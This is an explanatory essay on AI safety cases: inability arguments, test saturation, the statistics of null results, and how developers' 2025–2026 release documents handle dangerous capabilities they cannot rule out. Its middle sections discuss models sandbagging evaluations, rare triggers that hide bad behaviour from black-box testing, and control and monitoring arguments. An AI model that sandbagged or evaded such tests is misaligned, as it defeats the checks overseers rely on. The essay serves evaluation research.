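# Justifying AI safety when tests can no longer rule out dangerous capabilities

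## Inability arguments and why they depend on tests a model can fail

Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, test each new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. For instance, they check whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. Until about 2025, most of them justified release by arguing that the model had failed these tests and so could not cause such harm.

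A developer who writes that justification out in full has the beginnings of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aerospace, nuclear and automotive engineers used safety cases long before AI companies did (Feakins, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the method to a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics complained that fixed design rules did not push companies to assess the safety of their systems as a whole. Under this method, reviewers treat a system as unsafe until the developer's argument convinces them otherwise.

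Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. The scope specifies the system and the conditions of use. The objective defines "safe enough", for example as a chance of less than one in ten million per year of an event that kills a thousand people. The evidence is anything observable, such as test results, and the argument explains why that evidence shows that the system meets the objective. Buhl and colleagues also concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and that critics say they give false assurance.

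### The four families of safety argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts a developer's possible arguments for an AI system's safety into four families and illustrates them with a robber who might steal a diamond.

- **Inability.** The robber is an infant. An AI model of this kind could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power.
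- **Control.** The robber is in jail. The model might manage the harm if left alone, but a second model reads its outputs and blocks the dangerous ones.
- **Trustworthiness.** The robber does not steal. The model could do the harm and has the opportunity, but it reliably follows its developer's rules.
- **Deference.** The head of the security service says the diamond is secure. Here an AI adviser, whose judgement has proved at least as reliable as a human expert's, vouches for the model.

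Measures against misuse can fall under either control or trustworthiness. A filter on a model's outputs belongs to control, while Clymer and colleagues put a model's own resistance to jailbreaks (inputs that trick it into ignoring its rules) under trustworthiness. They expected that as models grew more capable, developers would rely on the families in roughly the order listed.

### From a threshold to a test result

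An inability argument starts from a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous capability that a developer or regulator sets in advance and at which stronger protections are required. By October 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a smaller company, Magic, had published policies built around such thresholds. A model that stays below every threshold can be released with ordinary protections.

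Evaluators cannot safely let a model try to build a weapon to find out whether it crosses the threshold, so they use a proxy task, a safe task that stands in for the dangerous one. For bioweapons, for example, Clymer and colleagues suggest that the model might have to score above 50 per cent on a set of questions about weapon development. To test whether a model could earn money and copy itself across the internet, they suggest the proxy might be to open an account, without help, on an online marketplace for odd jobs.

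The test result then has to carry the conclusion back up to the threshold, and Clymer and colleagues set out what must hold for it to do so:

1. A red team (people who play the attacker) has worked out how users, or the model itself, could cause the harm if nobody restricted the model.
2. Any model that fails the proxy tasks would also fail at those strategies.
3. The model does fail them, even after fine-tuning, which is further training on demonstrations of the task.
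4. Fine-tuning really does bring out whatever ability the model has.
5. The model will stay incapable while it is in service, even as it learns or as people modify it.
6. The red team is nearly as good as real attackers at finding strategies.

The argument depends on all six of these claims, but only the third is a test result. The other five are judgements about the test, the attackers and the future. If a reviewer gives each claim a 95 per cent chance of being true and treats them as independent, the chance that all six are true is 0.95⁶, or about 74 per cent. (The model may be harmless even if the argument fails.) Clymer and colleagues suggest compensating for weak claims with a margin of safety. The developer shows that the model also fails much easier versions of the task, so a cleverer prompt or better tools are unlikely to make it succeed at the full task. Their example of a system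 with plenty of margin is GPT-2, a very weak early language model.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies two premises behind inability arguments. The first is that a model that doesn't show a dangerous capability in testing probably cannot cause harm with it. The second is that evaluators will see weaker, precursor capabilities before the dangerous ones arrive. Without the second premise, evaluators who find nothing dangerous in this year's model have little warning of what next year's could do.

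### The cyber template

*Safety case template for frontier AI*, which Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) wrote with staff of what is now the UK AI Security Institute, is the fullest worked example of an inability argument. It is a template for a hypothetical system, so it contains no real results. It starts with the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and divides that claim into parts until each is small enough to test.

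The first split separates conventional attacks from novel ones. Nobody can list attacks that do not exist yet, so for novel attacks the developer promises to monitor, to revise the safety case if a new attack appears, and to take the model offline in an emergency. This branch is not really an inability argument. Goemans and colleagues admit that this branch is weak for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

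The template divides conventional attacks into risk models, each with an actor, a method and a target. Its running example is a "technical non-expert" who uses the AI system to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure. The template has seven tiers of actor, from a novice with no technical skill to a well-resourced nation state. The technical non-expert might be a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The next tier up is the "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience. Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of causing harm that comes from access to a model. In this example, it means that the model raises the analyst to the apprentice's level or higher.

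Because the number of possible combinations is large, the template has the developer test at least the easiest risk models, those that need the least sophisticated capabilities. If the AI model cannot help with those, it is unlikely to help with anything harder.

In the running example, the proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. A computer can mark the exercises because the string is either found or not. One set covers finding flaws and another covers exploiting them. To know which score should cause alarm, evaluators need to find out, ideally by experiment, how well non-experts and apprentices do on the same exercises with only an internet search to help them. The model then attempts the exercises alone, with a human guiding it, or as an assistant to human participants.

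The last part of the template concerns whether a failure was genuine. The evaluators may have put too little work into elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance, or the model may have been sandbagging, that is, underperforming on purpose. Goemans and colleagues attach "defeaters" to the steps of the tree, which are specific ways a step could be false. One awkward defeater is that evaluators under commercial pressure may pick tasks that the model happens to do badly. Another is that a nation state may train the model on a private collection of software flaws and get more out of it than the evaluators could.

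The inference from the easiest risk models to all the others deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. It assumes that what is hard for human attackers is hard for a model in the same order, which is far from obvious, though Goemans and colleagues do require developers to justify their choice of risk models with outside expertise. Even if the ordering is right, a single result can cover many harder risk models only while the model fails the easy tasks, and those are the tasks an improving model passes first. After that, the developer has to test the harder risk models one at a time, with tasks that are slower and more expensive to build.

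### Why this argument came first

Goemans and colleagues chose inability because it is the simplest and best understood argument, and because developers were already relying on it, whether or not they said so. According to the AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, anyone who uses capability tests to show that a system is safe is implicitly making this argument. Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, made the same point about low benchmark scores in Transformer's article *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*.

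Inability arguments are attractive because they depend on few other assumptions. If the model cannot help with an attack, it does not matter whether users are honest, whether the filters work or what the model is inclined to do. Theft also matters much less. Clymer and colleagues list secure weights (the trained parameters that make up the model) as a precondition for control and trustworthiness arguments, since a thief could run the model without its protections. Inability arguments have no such precondition because they already cover a model with every restriction removed. A thief can still train the model further, though, so the model must fall far enough short of dangerous capability that this training would not close the gap.

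Clymer and colleagues rate capability tests "strong" for the confidence they can give and mostly strong for practicality, but "weak" for scalability, meaning how well the argument applies to more powerful systems. They reason that a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably also have some of the dangerous capabilities, because the skills overlap.

Nobody who wrote these templates expected them to last. Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to rely on inability, but thought it was unlikely to remain the main focus "in the long run", since models would eventually cross the thresholds. The AI Security Institute said that confidence in an inability argument should fall as results approach the threshold, because doubts about the tests, the threshold itself and sandbagging all start to matter more. Around the start of 2025, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which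 develops tests of control measures, predicted in comments to the publication Transformer that inability arguments would fail within a year.

He was about right, at least for biology. In 2025, several companies released models with heavier safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. More recent safety cases treat inability as a supporting argument at best. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reworks an earlier case that relied on a model's inability to act by stealth or to understand its own situation. Many of the defeaters it lists would defeat an inability argument alone, and the new case withstands them only because it rests mainly on control. The paper finds "a strong case for removing"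 the inability branch.

### Saturation and the likelihood ratio

In practice, an inability argument usually stops working when its tests become saturated, meaning that models score so high that the results no longer separate dangerous models from harmless ones.

Researchers who study benchmarks in general use "saturated" a little differently. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a test saturated when the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest anyone has achieved. Its saturation index is $e^{-R^2}$, where $R$ is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. A gap of 0.3 standard errors gives 0.91, which the paper classes as very high saturation, and a gap of two gives 0.02. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks studied show saturation.

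One of the two senses can apply without the other. In the bioweapons example, where the threshold is 50 per cent, suppose the top five models score between 70 and 90 per cent. The test may still rank them well, but it cannot support an inability argument because every model is over the threshold. If all five instead score about 10 per cent, the test cannot rank them, but it still supports the argument because they are all well below the threshold.

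A model that does well on such a test is not necessarily dangerous. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (Luca Righetti, 2024) calls this a "weird one-directionality" and illustrates it with a series of increasingly demanding biology tests. Models had already matched PhD students, who could look anything up, on hard biology questions. But making a virus takes more than facts, so the next test was to find the fault in a failed laboratory procedure, where models were still well below PhD level. If they passed that, a sceptic could object that a layperson might not know what to ask or how to hold a pipette. Even a trial in which the model coached beginners through real laboratory work would leave room for objections. Models soon did much better on laboratory procedures. Transformer reports that by September 2024 OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75 per cent on correcting faulty laboratory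 instructions in Lab-Bench, a test released that July, against about 79 per cent for human experts with internet access.

The likelihood ratio makes the asymmetry precise. It is how much more probable a result is if the model is dangerous than if it is not:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{dangerous})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{not dangerous})}$$

The odds after the test are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 means the result provides no evidence, and the further the ratio is below 1, the more reassuring the result is.

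Suppose you think the odds are even that a new colleague speaks fluent Spanish, and you ask her to count to ten in it. Say that 99 fluent speakers in a hundred would pass, and so would half of non-speakers, because many people pick up the numbers on holiday. To update your odds, you multiply them by the probability of her result if she is fluent divided by its probability if she is not. If she fails, that ratio is 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, so the odds fall to 1 to 50 and you can be fairly sure she is not fluent. If she passes, the ratio is 0.99/0.5, or about 2, which raises the probability that she is fluent from a half to about two thirds. Now suppose every school has started to teach the numbers, so that 99 non-speakers in a hundred pass as well. The ratio for a pass is then 0.99/0.99, or 1, so a pass leaves the odds even.

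Dangerous-capability tests have become less informative in the same way. When harmless models usually failed them and a dangerous model would almost certainly have passed, a failure was good evidence of safety. How good depended on how many attempts the model had and how hard the evaluators tried. A failure on a saturated test would still be informative, but new models now pass whether or not they are dangerous, so the likelihood ratio for a pass is close to 1.

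Anthropic reached this point with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The model had saturated most of the automated tests of AI research ability, according to its system card (the developer's published report on the model's testing), quoted in The Memo's *Special edition* (2026). Those tests could therefore no longer help rule out the level of autonomy at which Anthropic's policy requires its next tier of protection. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that Anthropic instead based its judgement mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

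## What test results can prove about a missing capability

A failed test does not fully prove that a model lacks a capability, because the model might have succeeded with more attempts or better preparation. Statistics can account almost exactly for the limited number of attempts, but whether better preparation would have helped is a matter of assumptions that extra trials do not check.

### Zero successes in a hundred attempts

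Suppose an evaluator gives a model $n$ independent attempts at a task and the model fails every one. Let $p$ be the model's true chance of success on a single attempt. The chance of one failure is $1-p$, so the chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. A high $p$ would make such a run very unlikely, which lets the evaluator rule high values out. By convention, the evaluator rejects any $p$ that would produce the run less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest value left is the one for which

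$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

In logarithms this is $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05$, and $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model fails all 100 attempts, the evaluator can say with 95 per cent confidence that it succeeds less than about 3 per cent of the time. The exact limit after $n$ attempts, all failures, is $1-0.05^{1/n}$, or 2.95 per cent here. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives this formula for small medical trials.

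Medical researchers know this as the "rule of three" and apply it to side effects that nobody in a trial suffered. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes it as a regulatory requirement in drug safety. When a trial reports no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how many patients the researchers followed and for how long, and also how thoroughly they looked. The rule deals only with the numbers. If the researchers' methods would have missed a side effect, following more patients does not help. (The same arithmetic limits what a quiet period after a model's release can show, and what test flights can show about software that must almost never fail.)

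An attacker can make up for a low success rate by trying repeatedly. If each attempt has a 3 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is $1-0.97^{100}$, or about 95 per cent. How much repetition helps depends on the harm, because the attacker has to recognise a success. Someone hunting for software flaws knows at once when an exploit works, but someone following a recipe for a virus may be unable to tell one good answer from dozens of bad ones.

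Developers usually need the calculation in reverse, to find how many trials they need to support a claim. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, sets this up as a formal test. The evaluator fixes a threshold success rate in advance, runs the trials and counts the successes. The evaluator concludes that the capability is absent only if a model at the threshold would very rarely succeed so few times. "Absent" therefore means "rarer than the chosen threshold". For a threshold of 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, the evaluator needs 299 trials without a success. If the model succeeds once, the same claim requires 473 trials.

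Testing for many dangerous capabilities at once takes even more trials. An evaluator who tests for 20 capabilities, with a 5 per cent chance of a false all-clear on each, could have a 64 per cent chance of at least one false all-clear. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi work out corrections for this. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent by the number of capabilities, which for 20 capabilities roughly doubles the trials needed for each. They also describe a sequential test, in which the evaluator updates the likelihood ratio after every trial and stops once it is decisive either way. When the capability is absent, this takes up to 40 per cent fewer trials on average.

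Bukkapatnam and Karuturi then applied their tools to published evaluations. Several widely cited negative findings were underpowered for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims, meaning that the evaluators had run too few trials to have a good chance of supporting those claims even if the capability was absent. If a model fails 40 attempts out of 40, its true success rate could still be 7 per cent, so that test could never support a claim that the rate is below 1 per cent. The models may still have lacked the capabilities, but these tests could not show it.

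### How far a clean result moves the odds

To know how much a test result should change their minds, reviewers need the likelihood ratio as well as a confidence bound. Kaur (2026) worked out this ratio for a clean result, meaning a test with no harmful outputs, in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from APIsec Research Labs, a security company's research group. The paper covers how often models give harmful answers to hostile prompts, which depends on behaviour as well as ability, but the arithmetic is the same if "harmful answer" is replaced with "successful attempt".

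Kaur compares a riskier model, with harm rate $p_u$, and an acceptable one, with a lower rate $p_s$. The likelihood ratio of $n$ clean prompts is

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^{n}$$

A test of 520 prompts, the size of the popular benchmark AdvBench, does little to distinguish a model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts from an acceptable one that does so once in 2,000. The riskier model would give no harmful answers in the whole test about 59 per cent of the time, and the acceptable model about 77 per cent of the time, a ratio of 0.77. If the model gives none, a reviewer who started at even odds should lower the probability that it is the riskier one only from 50 per cent to about 44 per cent.

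The evidence is weak partly because the acceptable model's rate of harmful answers is half the riskier model's, and rates that close are hard to tell apart. Against a model that never gives a harmful answer, the ratio would be 0.59. Even that is weak evidence, mainly because the riskier model gives harmful answers so rarely that 520 prompts are more likely than not to produce none. In the table below, the acceptable model's rate is always half the riskier model's. The last column follows Kaur's example of a regulator who starts from even odds and treats releasing an unsafe model as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay.

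| Harm rate of the riskier model | Likelihood ratio of 520 clean prompts | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.07 | 914 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.77 | 9,203 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.97 | 92,096 |

Testing for a harm that is ten times rarer requires a benchmark ten times larger. Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that any single result can shift the odds within a fixed testing budget. With a budget of 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot even halve the odds if the riskier model's rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Nobody has good measurements of how often models help with biological or nuclear weapons, so Kaur does not claim that such help falls below this threshold. For any harm that does, Kaur advises looking for other evidence instead of building larger benchmarks. Having the judge also flag borderline answers can help, because it raises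 the measured rate and may bring it above the threshold.

Clean results are strong evidence when a risky model would often give harmful answers. If it would do so for 1 prompt in 100, 138 clean prompts halve the odds that the model is risky, and the full 520 lower a reviewer's estimate of that risk from 50 per cent to about 7 per cent. Kaur uses this against critics who regard safety benchmarks as nearly worthless, and the arithmetic supports the point. Kaur also says that, at this rate, a clean result carries 1.4 times the evidence of a single harmful answer. This is easy to misread, because both results count in the model's favour, since the riskier model should give about five harmful answers in 520 prompts and the acceptable one between two and three. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a single harmful answer counts against the model more strongly than a clean result counts for it.

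These figures all assume independent trials, but benchmark prompts are rarely independent. Benchmark writers produce many prompts from a few templates, so a model that refuses one prompt is likely to refuse others from the same template. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the average size of a family of similar prompts and $\rho$ is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much evidence as 153 independent ones, and the 3/n bound rises from 0.6 per cent to 2 per cent. Kaur treats the correction as a rough guide.

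Readers can seldom make even these calculations, because developers leave out the inputs. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one result that gave exact numbers for both the harmful cases and the cases tested. That result, in Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, was four bad prompts out of 328. But Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, so readers can't work out from the card how often a user would have received a bad answer.

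### Saturation in numbers

Saturation can remove a test's value even after many trials. As a hypothetical example, suppose 200 of 1,000 new models are dangerous, so the probability of danger before any test is 20 per cent. A dangerous model passes the test 95 per cent of the time.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that 190 of those pass a capability test. While the test is hard, only 5 per cent of the harmless models pass. Of the 770 models that fail, 10 are dangerous, so a fail cuts the probability of danger from 20 per cent to about 1.3 per cent. Later, harmless models improve and 90 per cent of them pass. Of the 910 models that now pass, 190 are dangerous, so a pass only raises the probability from 20 per cent to about 21 per cent.

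| Invented example | Harmless models that pass | Probability of danger after a fail | Probability of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before saturation | 5% | 1.3% | 83% |
| After saturation | 90% | 11% | 21% |

Only the harmless models behave differently between the two rows. Fails are now rarer and are weaker evidence that a model lacks the dangerous capability, because only 90 models fail and 10 of them are still dangerous.

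### What every null result takes for granted

The example assumes that 95 per cent of dangerous models pass the test. Suppose that only half pass, because the evaluators used clumsy tools or the models underperformed on purpose. On the unsaturated test, 100 dangerous models and 760 harmless ones would then fail, so a model that failed would have about a 12 per cent chance of being dangerous, instead of 1.3 per cent. Running more trials would not reveal the mistake if the cause of failure were present in every attempt, because the model would keep failing.

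**The proxy tasks must match the real ones.** If a quiz on making a pathogen is easier than the real task and requires the same knowledge, a model that fails the quiz is unlikely to manage the real task. But a failure can be misleading if the model could do the real task in a way the proxy does not cover. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) require evaluators to have thought of every relevant capability, to have tests for all of them (or good reason to think one test predicts another), and to make the tests realistic. They know of no agreed procedure for showing that a list of threats is complete. They add that some abilities may appear only once millions of people and other AI systems are interacting with a model.

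**The evaluators must have drawn out the model's best performance.** Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart describe a failure to do this in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 per cent of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. The Naptime project then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps. With this scaffolding, the model exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times. More trials with the original set-up would have measured the 5 per cent more precisely, but would not have revealed this capability.

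Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's ability but never an upper bound, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached its limit. That is true, but, as they accept, a safety case against misuse only has to show that the evaluators are better at drawing out dangerous abilities than any attacker will be. Evaluators may have versions of the model without safety training, and they can fine-tune it for the dangerous task. With those advantages they can probably outdo amateurs, but perhaps not a nation state. The advantages disappear if someone steals or publishes the weights.

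**The model must not have been sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming.** Balesni and colleagues describe three ways to argue this. Evaluators can show that the model is incapable of sandbagging, monitor its reasoning for signs of it, or train it out. Each has a gap. The first argument becomes circular when the test measures the same abilities that sandbagging requires. Monitoring works only while the model plans in text that evaluators can read.

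Developers can try to train out deliberate underperformance by fine-tuning the model on examples of excellent performance on tasks just like those in the test. The model should then struggle to feign incompetence. The examples must be at least as good as the model's hidden best and must suit its strengths. Balesni and colleagues imagine a model that solves physics problems best by simulation. If its training examples all use algebra, the fine-tuning may steer it away from its better method. In long tasks, the model's own earlier steps lead it into situations unlike the training examples, and an advanced model might notice the difference and start underperforming again. Barnett and Thiergart add that nobody can write examples of an ability that no human has, such as finding a kind of software flaw that humans have not discovered.

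**Later tools must not add the capability.** Naptime's scaffolding came after the original benchmark result, and a deployed model will be used with many such improvements. It may also learn missing parts of a dangerous task from material in users' prompts, so narrowly failing each part in tests is less reassuring than it looks. Clymer and colleagues ask for a wide margin of safety partly because such additions are hard to rule out. Repeating the tests helps, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that developers cannot run them constantly.

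Two theoretical papers from 2026 examine the limits of testing when evaluators see only a model's inputs and outputs. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) prove that random samples can establish a model's average performance on a known range of tasks, such as a success rate below 1 per cent, whatever goes on inside the model. They also prove that finite testing cannot in general establish claims about every possible input, such as "nobody can get this model to help with a weapon", because all the exceptions could be among inputs that nobody tried.

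Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers a model that behaves badly only in response to a trigger that is rare in tests and common in use. Suppose the trigger appears in 1 test input in 10,000 and the evaluator draws 1,000 inputs at random. There is about a 90% chance that no test contains the trigger, in which case the model looks exactly like a safe one. If the trigger is always present in real use and always causes harm, every method of estimating the risk will be wrong by more than 22 percentage points on average for some such model. For evaluators who choose each input based on earlier answers, Srivastava still proves a minimum worst-case error, but that minimum is tiny, at most a quarter of the trigger's frequency. The limit becomes severe again if someone hides the trigger with cryptography, so that finding it without a secret key would take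 an impractical amount of computing. Srivastava finds that looking inside the model can help if the probe is reliable and the evaluator has samples from real use. These results concern models built to be hard to test and do not show that ordinary models contain such triggers.

### Whether harder tests can restore the argument

The natural response is better testing, which Kaur's own mathematics supports. A test's value depends on how much its results differ between dangerous and harmless models. For example, an expert red-team campaign might succeed against 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If it fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. By Kaur's calculation, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to match that campaign at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. The percentages are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real campaign.

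Skill alone does not produce this effect. If the experts succeed against 90 per cent of dangerous models and 85 per cent of acceptable ones, five failed campaigns together provide less evidence than one failure in the previous example. This could easily happen in biology, where an expert who gets a working method from a model may have supplied the difficult parts. A high attack success rate is therefore weak evidence of a red team's value unless the team also reports its rate against harmless models.

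Kaur therefore asks for a positive control, a model already known to have the capability, to measure how often the campaign detects that capability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models, but almost none publish the rate. The corresponding rate for acceptable models is harder to estimate, because evaluators first need a model that they know to be acceptable. And if the model under test sandbags while the control does not, the campaign will seem better at telling dangerous models from acceptable ones than it is. It is also hard to run enough trials. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, choosing each in light of the last answer, has run only one trial. A second trial requires a different expert or a fresh approach, and experts in bioweapons or advanced hacking are scarce.

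Harder tasks help in the same way as long as harmless models fail them and dangerous ones pass, but evaluators have to keep rebuilding them as models improve. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), a mathematical model of testing programmes, recommends splitting effort between tests for the most severe dangers and tests close to what current models can do, so that evaluators can track progress without falling far behind. The step that makes a task hard must also be one that stops real attackers. A commenter on *dangerous capability tests should be harder*, who had learned to use a pipette as a high-school intern, called that skill a very thin line of defence.

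A more discriminating test is more likely to give the correct result, whether or not the model has the capability. Such a test can restore the inability argument for a while if the model lacks the capability, but it will only make the danger clearer if the model has it.

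## What developers' release documents say once a danger cannot be ruled out

When a capability test is no longer conclusive, the developer still has to decide whether to release the model and with what protections. Developers explain these decisions in system cards, in published safety policies and, since Anthropic prepared to go public in 2026, in a prospectus. These are the companies' own accounts, so their exact wording matters. A company may say that it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability, that it "treats" its model as having the capability, or that the model has it. These are three different claims, even if the company applies the same protections in each case.

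### Protection without proof

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a package of safeguards against misuse and theft that it had not applied to a model before. Its policy called for ASL-3 once a model could "significantly assist" people with basic scientific training in obtaining, making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic reported that Opus 4 had clearly beaten its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some proxy tasks, and that some outside red-teamers had found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Anthropic did not claim that Opus 4 could provide such assistance, but it "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3 and applied the protections as a precaution.

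Under the rule Anthropic described when it announced the release, a model needs the stronger protections if it has reached a threshold, or if the company has "not yet determined" that it is sufficiently far below one. Anthropic therefore doesn't have to show that a model is dangerous before applying the protections, but it has to show that the model falls well short of the threshold to leave them off, as it had done for Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic also applied them to Opus 4 because it wanted them ready before it needed them and expected to improve them through use. It was still assessing the model, and said it might return to the weaker standard if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold.

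OpenAI did much the same two months later with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and run software for a user. It treated the agent as "High" in biology, the level at which its policy requires stronger safeguards. It acknowledged in the system card that it had no definitive evidence the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026, it took the same precaution against cyber-attacks with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model.

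On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber-attack capability in its policy. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* said that the model had reached that level. OpenAI released Astra anyway, but gave only a small group of testers its full cyber capabilities. The policy has no level above Critical, so OpenAI could not argue that Astra fell short of a higher one.

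### The claim moves up one threshold

For Opus 4, Anthropic gave up the inability argument at the ASL-3 threshold and relied on safeguards against what the model might already be able to do. It still used the inability argument at the next threshold. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required a follow-up assessment of any model that moved up to ASL-3, "to confirm that further safeguards are not necessary", and the company determined that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4.

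By 2026, Anthropic had one threshold for existing kinds of chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and another for new kinds (CB-2). MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1, describes a model over CB-2 as one that would let a well-resourced team do without the extremely specialised expertise needed to design and deploy a novel weapon.

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that "we treat the model as having" CB-1 capabilities, but judged that it did not cross CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and added that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors, the same actors that CB-2 describes. The CB-2 judgment therefore depends on a fine distinction between helping such a team significantly and replacing the rare experts it would otherwise need. Anthropic reached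 the same two conclusions about Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and in November it again judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not cross CB-2.

These verdicts rest largely on experts' judgement of the models' weaknesses. According to *Overview*, hugobowne's unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic cited as evidence in April that the model lacked open-ended scientific reasoning, skill at sorting hypotheses and calibration on truly novel work.

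*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes more numbers from Mythos 5.2's card. Participants had 16 hours to work with the model on one of two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in the time without it. Yet no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic described pervasive failures of judgement, such as overrating the novelty of small variations on existing work.

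If a working day is eight hours, the participants did 15 days' work in two. According to MCNAIR, Anthropic assesses whether a model can replace expert researchers or meaningfully accelerate them, and a sevenfold saving looks like meaningful acceleration, at least of the desk work. The rule-out must therefore rest on the poor quality of the plans, but it is unclear how poor they had to be. thezvi agrees with the verdict but asks what higher number would have triggered the threshold. A reader cannot work out a likelihood ratio for 3 out of 10 without knowing what a model over the threshold would have scored.

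MCNAIR also points out that the assessment relies heavily on labour-intensive exercises with people. The newest automated test for CB-2 that it knew of was an RNA design task that Anthropic introduced in May with Claude Opus 4.8.

### The rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's February 2026 decision on Claude Opus 4.6 shows how weak the evidence for a rule-out could become under its old policy. The threshold, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. The model had roughly reached the benchmark levels below which Anthropic could simply rule out that ability, so the main evidence left was the staff survey. Anthropic still determined that the model was below the threshold, but said that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. As a precaution, it published a report on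 the risk that the model might sabotage its developer's work, similar to the one the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original version matched each capability level with a set of protections and committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put them in place in time. Version 3.0 calls for a strong argument that the risk is acceptable, but does not specify the argument's form.

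Anthropic now publishes two regular documents under the policy. The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out public goals. One was to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as the combined efforts of the outside researchers Anthropic pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records this goal as completed in October 2026. The Risk Report, due every three to six months, covers all the company's deployed models together. According to hugobowne's *Section 2*, when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it has to discuss how the model affects the last report.

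A risk report can still contain inability claims. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* bases its argument about misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developer did not intend) on eight claims. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others concern how Anthropic trained the models and how it would catch harmful behaviour. The report rates several of the dangers with phrases such as "somewhat unlikely" and "very unlikely", whereas assessments under the old policy determined whether a model had crossed a threshold.

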